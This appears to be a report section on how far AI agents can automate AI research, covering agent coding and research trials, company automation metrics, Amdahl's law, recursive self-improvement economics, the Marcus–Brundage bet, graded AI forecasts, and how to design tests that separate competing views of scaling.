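Finding a missing ingredient may require the very abilities that today's systems lack. Someone looking for a new way of learning has to work on unfamiliar problems, learn from months of failed experiments and decide what to try next without being told. Sutskever, Sutton and Byrnes each think LLMs are bad at one of these. If they are right, agents could keep improving the current kind of system without ever finding a different one. But research also includes writing code and running experiments that someone else has specified, and agents are much better at those.

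### Writing code and running experiments

Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had already put the figure at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026, so the two numbers probably count different things. Neither measures how much faster research is going.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds more to it than one that fixes a bug in five minutes. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Falling attendance at office hours is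 more persuasive evidence. Several OpenAI teams held these sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

Agents are also good at experiments with a clear target. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

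In a harder test, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on the flawed answers of a weaker one. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap. The Next Web reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap and the agents recovered 97%.

A program could score every attempt in that test, so the agents could try many methods and keep the best. The same approach might find a missing ingredient if someone could find a way to score it. For continual learning, agents could propose thousands of learning rules, without needing good judgment about which looked promising, and keep those that produced the largest gain from experience on a test like *Continual Learning Bench*.

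Searching for a missing ingredient is harder than searching for a proof, partly because each trial involves training a model, which takes far more computation than checking a page of mathematics. Also, a rule that works in a small model over 40 tasks may fail in a large one over a year, so the search could easily produce a rule that works only on the test.

### Choosing what to investigate

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that no program can score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas an LLM adopts, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles its training data. The answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up.

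For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in the OpenClaw wrapper for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. An author from each original paper then reviewed the result as a conference submission. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only in ways such as dealing with a bug in the wrapper, extending a deadline and asking the agents to rewrite unreadable prose. The agents also started with sensible ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own first approaches.

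They did badly once those ideas ran into trouble. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and tried no new ones in the remaining 110 hours. It argued instead that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in both papers, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

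Most ideas tried in a search for a new learning algorithm would probably fail, so an agent that gives up too early would be at a serious disadvantage. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own wrapper, Codex. That agent found better data but also made no new contribution, and it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, had their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, and they had six days to work on questions that people had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon. Still, neither paper came close to acceptance, and the team has released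 the reviews. Before the test, the median prediction among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better, so failure did not seem certain.

The result describes models from mid-2026. Earlier trials without extended reasoning had gone so badly that the team did not ask the authors to review them, so better models may well do better. Anthropic has some evidence of this from comparing the next step a model proposed during a research session with the step a person had chosen. The model's step was better 51% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But choosing the next step in a project someone else has set up is a much smaller decision than choosing or abandoning the project. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle whether models can make those larger decisions, since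 people had chosen the problem.

### What the developers' measures mean

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

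OpenAI's definition includes no success rate and no limit on human help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Ramez Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data, an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes, also seems far below what an intern can do. If success fell with task length as it does on METR's average curve, an agent with that horizon would complete only about 8% of three-day tasks. Naam's estimate and OpenAI's claim can both be true, because a system that sometimes finishes such a task with help meets the definition.

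OpenAI and Naam disagree more about the trend. OpenAI reports that success rates, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes, generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. Naam finds slow growth between June and October. The periods barely overlap, so agents may have improved quickly and then slowed.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures who does the work, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90%, and none of the work had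 reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A more basic problem is that Claude's share can rise without people doing any less. Suppose staff lead 100 pieces of work a month, and Claude then leads 35 extra analyses that weren't worth doing without agents. If each piece counts equally, Claude leads 35 out of 135, or 26%, while people still lead 100.

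Staff estimates are also hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview. For research to go four times as fast, the human time per project would have to fall by three quarters. Yet Claude led only 1% of the work that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The respondents were probably thinking of code and experiments rather than finished discoveries. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

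*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. That share should rise if agents replace researchers, but it also rises when a company buys more chips.

### Why the remaining human work sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: eight for coding, running experiments and writing up, and two for choosing the question and judging the results. If agents did the eight weeks of work instantly, the project would still take two weeks. Automating 80% of the work therefore makes research at most five times as fast.

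In general, if agents do a share f of the work and do it s times as fast as people,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if agents are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. It already applies at Anthropic, where Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

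Experiments also take computing time. If the ten-week project includes a week of waiting for a model to train, the maximum speed-up falls from 5 times to 3.3 times. Researchers might get round this by thinking harder and running fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how far extra labour can replace computing. They found that it could do so fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models.

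The limit of five could rise if agents take over more of the remaining work. It is also less of an obstacle to the AI Futures argument than it sounds, because a fivefold speed-up would still cut a ten-year search for a missing ingredient to two years. Agents could therefore make the date much earlier without ever choosing a research direction. However, the limit does rule out an explosive acceleration while people still do a fixed fifth of the work.

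### Would the loop keep itself going?

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists examined this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from an engineer using a coding agent to an AI that builds its successor alone, so they ask the narrower question of whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration".

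They break the loop into links, such as the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Each link's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, as Envisioning explains. For example, if a 10% improvement leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total never exceeds 20% and the acceleration dies out. If the 10% leads to 12% and then 14.4%, each round is larger than the last.

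Cunningham and colleagues do not know which case applies. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them write that the link from model capability to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. They think shortages of data, computing or experiments could stop the acceleration, but they do not consider the evidence for any of these to be overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They call their numerical estimates very loose. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more confident that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but they wrote before most of the company data existed.

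Even a strong loop might improve models at AI research more than at other work, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues list. Tom Reed makes this his main objection in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise most jobs. A more efficient learner wouldn't help if the data didn't exist, and automated researchers couldn't simulate a job they didn't understand well enough to judge.

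Reed's argument is strong against the claim that a company could automate its own research and soon have a system that is good at everything. It is weaker if the agents discover how to learn on the job. A new employee also arrives without data about the company and gets it by working there. A system that learned as efficiently could do the same, but it would need access to the workplace and time to practise.

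### If agents found the ingredient, who would be right?

Suppose that in 2028 LLM agents discover an algorithm that lets a model retain what it learns from experience, and that systems using it reach general capability after earlier ones had stalled. The missing-ingredient camp would say it was right because a further idea was necessary. The sufficiency camp would reply that scaling today's systems was enough because they produced the idea. Brockman could say his curve had always included new inventions.

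The doubters would be right about the design. The new system's weights would change during use, so by the definition used here it would no longer belong to the current paradigm. But anyone who had expected progress to require a human insight would be wrong, as would anyone who had expected AGI much later because an ingredient was missing.

It would also matter whether people or agents chose the direction. If people had decided to look for continual learning, designed the test and set agents to search for the best score, the agents would have needed little beyond what they can already do. Sutton and Byrnes could accept that result without changing their view of LLMs. They would find it much harder to explain agents that had chosen the problem, abandoned the dead ends and recognised what they had found, because those agents would have made a major discovery without the ingredient supposedly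 needed to make one. Outsiders would need the prompts, the failed attempts and a record of every human decision to tell the two cases apart.

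## What have forecasters and bettors predicted, and how have they done?

Some forecasts had come due by late 2026 and can be checked. Most forecasts are about when an ability will arrive, and very few are about the method that will produce it, so a forecaster who gives a late date may not think anything is missing from the current approach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect economic change to take decades because organisations adapt slowly, whatever the models can do. Demis Hassabis thinks something is missing, but he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years.

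### What researchers say in surveys

The best-known survey question about whether current methods will lead to AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the researchers who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people responded to its survey (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). About 67% of them were academics, 19% worked for companies and a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

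The 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 36% answered the questions in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. If the same share answered the AGI questions, there were 171 respondents, and about 130 of them were doubtful.

The wording is a bigger problem, because OpenAI had only just introduced reasoning models and a respondent could reasonably have taken "scaling up" to mean larger pretraining runs. Someone who expected those to fail, but expected reinforcement learning and better wrappers to succeed, could have answered "unlikely" while holding the sufficiency view. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continuous learning and structured memory of past events among the specific weaknesses the panel identified. Agents have since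 become much better at long tasks, but continuous learning and memory are still in dispute. A new survey with clearer wording would be more useful than this one, which came before nearly all the results of 2026.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) whether and when AGI will arrive. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held the experts' median views on both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. The definition of AGI is demanding, because the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical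 occupation.

Such dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median year for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For automating every occupation, it was 2116. The two outcomes are nearly the same, so the 69-year difference can't come from different views about LLMs.

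AI Impacts' latest survey, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Claude had a human collaborator on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem, so the prediction may not have failed in the strictest sense, but the researchers clearly expected much slower progress.

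### Dates from individuals

Some of the forecasts below come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects public predictions and gives her verdicts on those already due. The Metaculus figures are median estimates from a forecasting website open to anyone.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 |
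| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same kind of learning on the job | End of 2028 |
| Eli Lifland | 2025 | AI automates coding, then outperforms the best AI researchers | May 2031, then March 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2025 | AGI | About 2035 |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost all tasks | 2027 or 2028 |
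| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

Patel offered his dates as even bets. The first is for an AI that can do the taxes "as well as a competent general manager could in a week", which includes hunting for receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. The second is for an AI that learns "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences as well as a human editor would.

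Kokotajlo replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast page that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about the second date. He expected automated AI research to bring forward innovations that might otherwise take until 2032. Both men therefore expected learning on the job to require an innovation, but they disagreed about how quickly people or AI would find it.

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also called the remaining problems "surmountable" but difficult, and said that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". Ilya Sutskever expects AI that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years. Steven Byrnes gives "probably 5 to 25 years" for the next paradigm. Both ranges begin around 2030, when some defenders of scaling also expect AGI, so knowing exactly when it arrived would not show whose account was correct.

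Doubts about robots may similarly explain some of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates, because the later date is for the first general AI system, which must be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things.

Several forecasters have moved their dates. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2027 when he wrote *AI 2027*, and 2028 by June 2025. The scenario's original forecast gave 2028 as a rough median for a superhuman coder. Lifland, a co-author, later got May 2031 for a similar milestone when he put his median assumptions into a model. Observer reports that in February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

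Amodei has continued to predict early dates. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners "in late 2026 or early 2027". At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering end to end, which means by January 2027 at the latest. OpenAI's own agents needed help with longer tasks in 2026, so this forecast looks too early, at least if "end to end" means without supervision.

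Two forecasts in Taylor's collection are about method. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, expects no new trends by 2035 beyond transformer language models, scaled pretraining, reasoning and the use of more kinds of data. He will probably have been wrong if the best systems of the late 2030s use a new kind of learner. Richard Sutton says LLMs will not represent "the leading edge of AI for more than a decade", which will have been wrong if those systems are still LLMs.

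### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Each has also promised to donate his own stake even if he wins, so the bet mainly decides who picks the charities.

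At these odds, Brundage needs a 10/11 (91%) chance of winning to break even on average. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. In early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage only a 17% chance. If they were right, his expected loss would be $16,260.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of the bet between Marcus and Brundage. A panel that both men accept will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The panel should not rule a task infeasible just because nobody has tried it. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The list of tasks excludes physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar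 kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

No judges have ruled yet, so the last column gives estimates for December 2026.

| Task | Relevant evidence | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Models answer questions about long videos, but that doesn't test whether they get the jokes | Unclear |
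| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Taylor judged that AI could "perhaps" do this by the end of 2025 | Probably |
| 3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious invented facts | Agents can look up facts, but experienced users disagree about their prose | Unclear |
| 4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC Prize's games, which are small and turn-based | Partly |
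| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | A wrapper can check that each case exists, but not whether the argument would persuade a judge | Unclear |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Claude has written much longer proofs, but Lean caught the errors | Not shown |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No known book comes close | No |
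| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No known screenplay comes close | No |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | AI has helped to solve famous problems in mathematics | Disputed |
| 10. Turn existing mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | AI has written many Lean proofs, though mostly of its own results | Probably |

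In the September 2026 post on Astra that gleem quoted, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. If success means passing the full test in front of judges, he was right. But the bet only requires feasibility, and by that standard his verdict already looked harsh for novels. It looks worse for task 10 after the Lean proofs of October and November. Marcus and Brundage later narrowed that task to 20 papers that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, or close to it, and the AI must convert all 20.

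Task 9 would be the hardest to judge. Levent Alpöge says he set the direction for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is more than "little or no human involvement". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result might come closer, but it still needs outside confirmation. The judges would also have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery, and whether a proof can be paradigm-shifting if Terence Tao says it taught mathematicians almost nothing.

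Brundage needs to win at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, because the other seven would leave him one short. There is little evidence that AI can do good creative work. In a mid-2026 check of earlier predictions, *Hurtling through 2026* judged that AI could probably make a simple visual novel (a choose-your-own-adventure game with pictures) as good as the worst ones on sale. Its harder target, an original game with at least ten hours of excellent writing, is closer to what tasks 7 and 8 require.

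This makes the bet a poor test of the sufficiency view. A system could do nearly any intellectual task a competent person can and still fail to write anything worthy of an Oscar. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. A win for Brundage wouldn't settle the question either, because the terms allow any design, including one with the ingredient Marcus says is missing.

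Marcus once promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT that was "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger" could understand whole novels and films. The promise, which darawk quoted in an online discussion, would have tested whether scaling alone was enough. OpenAI never built that system, because it added reinforcement learning and tools along the way, so the test never took place.

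### Four earlier predictions

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and he concluded that a text-trained model would never learn it, even "GPT-5000". His prediction about this example was wrong. GPT-4 handled such questions with ease a year later, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness*. GPT-4's training also included images, but GPT-3.5, trained on text and code, could answer simple versions. Text does contain the information, since a model can infer it from many descriptions that never state it. LeCun's broader claim, that agents need a different kind of model to act reliably in the physical world, is still open.

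Two months later, Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in Nautilus, where he wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". If that was a forecast about capability, it was wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and the best score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising since. Marcus can fairly say that much of the later progress did not come from pretraining. But reinforcement learning of a neural network is also deep learning, so the title was a poor forecast even if pretraining alone had slowed. The quoted sentence is harder to refute than the title because it includes "perhaps".

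Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. When the six months ended in September, Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of how much programming AI does. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts it as a miss. Anthropic still put Claude's share of its code at about 80% in 2026, and Boris Cherny's higher estimate came months after the deadline. Amodei's prediction was roughly right for Anthropic, but he was wrong about how soon it would come true across the industry.

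*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes many predictions, so its authors graded it by pace. In February 2026 they estimated that events had moved at about two-thirds of the scenario's speed. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after 48 months, in April 2029. Their more recent estimate, which Todd cites, is 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 80%, the same event would happen in August 2028.

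The scenario was therefore too fast overall, though much closer than most forecasts of the time. It underestimated earnings, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors meant it to show the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so it would be unfair to count every delay as a failed forecast. They also did the grading themselves, and an average pace can hide a milestone that never arrives. For example, if continual learning needed a discovery that nobody could make, the score might look good until the year that discovery was due.

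### Do larger samples show who was right?

The AI Digest, a newsletter, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
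| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure several months old. They underestimated revenue even though they were unusually optimistic about AI, with half of them expecting machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

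A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute underestimated progress in 2026 by a wider margin. Todd reports that most of its forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April. Todd was on the panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. He concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

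Taylor reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that most of the predictions for 2025 she graded had overestimated AI. These included Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and a claim that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. She warns that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking progress. Todd's sample is mostly predictions about benchmark scores and revenue, which have grown quickly, while the boldest claims in Taylor's are about whole jobs or general intelligence.

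AI Forecast Ledger shows how much the choice of predictions matters. It records "the loudest public predictions about AI", and of the five it had settled by 4 September 2026, only one had come true. All five predicted that AI would achieve something impressive, so none could count as a miss for the doubters. Including LeCun's prediction about the table and Marcus's about the wall would give the doubters two misses. They would also have a success if the list included Marcus's forecast that no system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025, which Taylor marked correct.

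Even the Ledger's one success is debatable. The Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, based on his bet with the researcher Paul Christiano. But Yudkowsky had only put the chance at more than 16%, against Christiano's 8%, so he was closer to the truth but hadn't said that it would probably happen.

A fairer method is to score probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his score is 0.6², or 0.36. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. If the Riemann proof counts, his score is 0.93², or 0.86. McLau's score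 is better, but their questions and deadlines differed, and one forecast each is little evidence of their judgement.

Doubters have often treated the failures of models at the time as lasting limits. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon equal world-class mathematicians, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Optimists have more often been right that a skill would improve but wrong about how soon AI would replace whole jobs. Patel has said much the same about forecasters with short and long timelines, although revenue growth does not fit this pattern.

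People who expect a missing ingredient to arrive soon can also make the optimists' mistake. One forecaster in Taylor's collection wrongly predicted in 2025 that a small model that constantly updated its own weights would match GPT-4 within six months.

To rank the two sides, someone would have to ask both the same questions in advance, and choose questions on which they disagreed. The AI Digest survey met the first condition. Participants who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts on average than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Benchmark forecasts may also fail to capture the disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the training company Mechanize, who has long timelines because he thinks benchmark scores reveal less about progress towards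 AGI, not because he expects scores to rise slowly.

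## Which observations would tell the two predictions apart?

The useful questions are those to which the two sides expect different answers. A likelihood ratio measures how far a result separates them:

likelihood ratio = P(result | sufficiency view) / P(result | missing-ingredient view)

A ratio above 1 favours the sufficiency view, one below 1 favours the missing-ingredient view, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. People can update by multiplying their prior odds for the sufficiency view by the ratio.

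Suppose a study follows an agent with fixed weights and a new employee through a year in the same job. The probabilities below are invented. The last column shows how probable the sufficiency view becomes for someone who started at 50%.

| Result | If sufficiency is right | If an ingredient is missing | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improves as much as the employee | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
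| It improves much less | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |
| A coding benchmark score rises next year | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The score does not rise | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |

A doubter who gave the sufficiency view a 20% chance would raise that to 60% if the agent kept up with the employee. Failure would change people's estimates less than success would, because the sufficiency view allows for agents that aren't good enough yet.

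A higher benchmark score changes almost nobody's mind, because both sides expected it. If ten such rises were independent, together they would move an undecided person from 50% to 63% confidence that scaled-up models with agent wrappers will reach general capability. They may count for less than that, because one new model can raise all ten scores at once.

Some spectacular results would also fail to tell the two predictions apart. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But doubters already expect reinforcement learning to work best on such tasks. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicts that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". A horizon of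 even one month on work that nobody can check automatically would be stronger evidence against his view.

### What spoils a test

A flaw in a test can let a system pass whichever view is right. Suppose a flaw has a 40% chance of making a failing agent look successful in the year-long study. The probability of a pass then rises from 60% to 76% under the sufficiency view and from 10% to 46% under the missing-ingredient view, so the likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 6 to 1.7.

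The most familiar flaw in such tests is that models may have trained on similar tasks. *Numberwang*, a pilot study from January 2025, tested whether 11 LLMs could find hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. The models proposed lists and were told which ones fitted. The best model found four of the ten rules. One rule proved easier than expected, possibly because it was a variation on a sequence that people have often written about. The planned full experiment would randomly generate small artificial worlds, with invented words for everything in them. A model might have to discover by experiment that splorficating a zorple doubles its zibblosity, a fact that could not have appeared in its training text. Developers could still train models on thousands of similar worlds, so the safeguard is to create the tasks after training ends and keep their format secret until the test.

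Tests based on history are harder to protect from leaked answers. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a way to check a system's research questions against what scientists went on to do. The protocol controls every document the system can look up, but the model's pretraining data may already describe the later work. The protocol therefore includes disclosing and auditing this risk, though the paper does not claim to remove it.

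Engineers can also tailor a wrapper to the test, so they should freeze it before anyone chooses the tasks, then use it unchanged on all of them, as Rodionov did with the general agent. They should report which wrapper they used, because GPT-6 Astra's score on the same games differed by 37 points between two general wrappers.

A person may supply the key step in a discovery credited to AI. Ruthenis objects to one reported AI discovery because the scientists chose a problem they knew would yield an easy result and then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. He estimates that choosing the problem was about 90% of the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends fixing and recording the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knows the result.

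Either side can change its definitions after seeing the results. Patel argues that this is sometimes justified. If he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he says, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, and he concluded that work requires more than he had realised. That is a reasonable conclusion, but someone who draws it after every success can never be proved wrong. Each side should therefore write down in advance what it will conclude from a pass and from a failure. *Numberwang* tried this by asking readers to predict its main result and say whether a different one would change their minds. It asked those who said no to suggest a stronger experiment.

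Finally, a company may change a commercial model without telling anyone. If the model had begun to update its weights, its success would wrongly count as evidence for the sufficiency view, which holds that such updates are unnecessary. With an openly available model, researchers can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any weight changes, before and after the study. For a closed model, an independent auditor would have to do this inside the company and confirm that the system has no undeclared parts.

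### Tests the disputants have proposed

Two predictions can be checked at the end of December 2026. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic expected that an agent could do someone's taxes from start to finish by then, and Patel (2025) said he would bet against it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Douglas also predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

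The tax prediction is easy to judge once someone sets a required success rate. "Satisfying" is much vaguer. Patel expects companies to release something they call continual learning long before it works as well as it does in people, so he and Douglas could both claim to have been right about the same product. Neither prediction specifies a method, and an agent that did the taxes with a new learning algorithm would support the missing-ingredient view.

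Patel and Ryan Greenblatt disagree about whether AI will fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people. Greenblatt thinks it probably will. He thinks current AIs lag behind people in judging their own work reliably and in learning from few examples, but he regards both as differences of degree. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI. Greenblatt would be right if agents with fixed weights ran whole research programmes while still needing far more practice than people. Patel's view would look better if a new algorithm for efficient learning had to be found before agents could do this.

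Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the consequences might invalidate his other predictions. He expected that longer reasoning would not achieve this. But he gave no threshold for "solved", so people could disagree about whether AI had done it.

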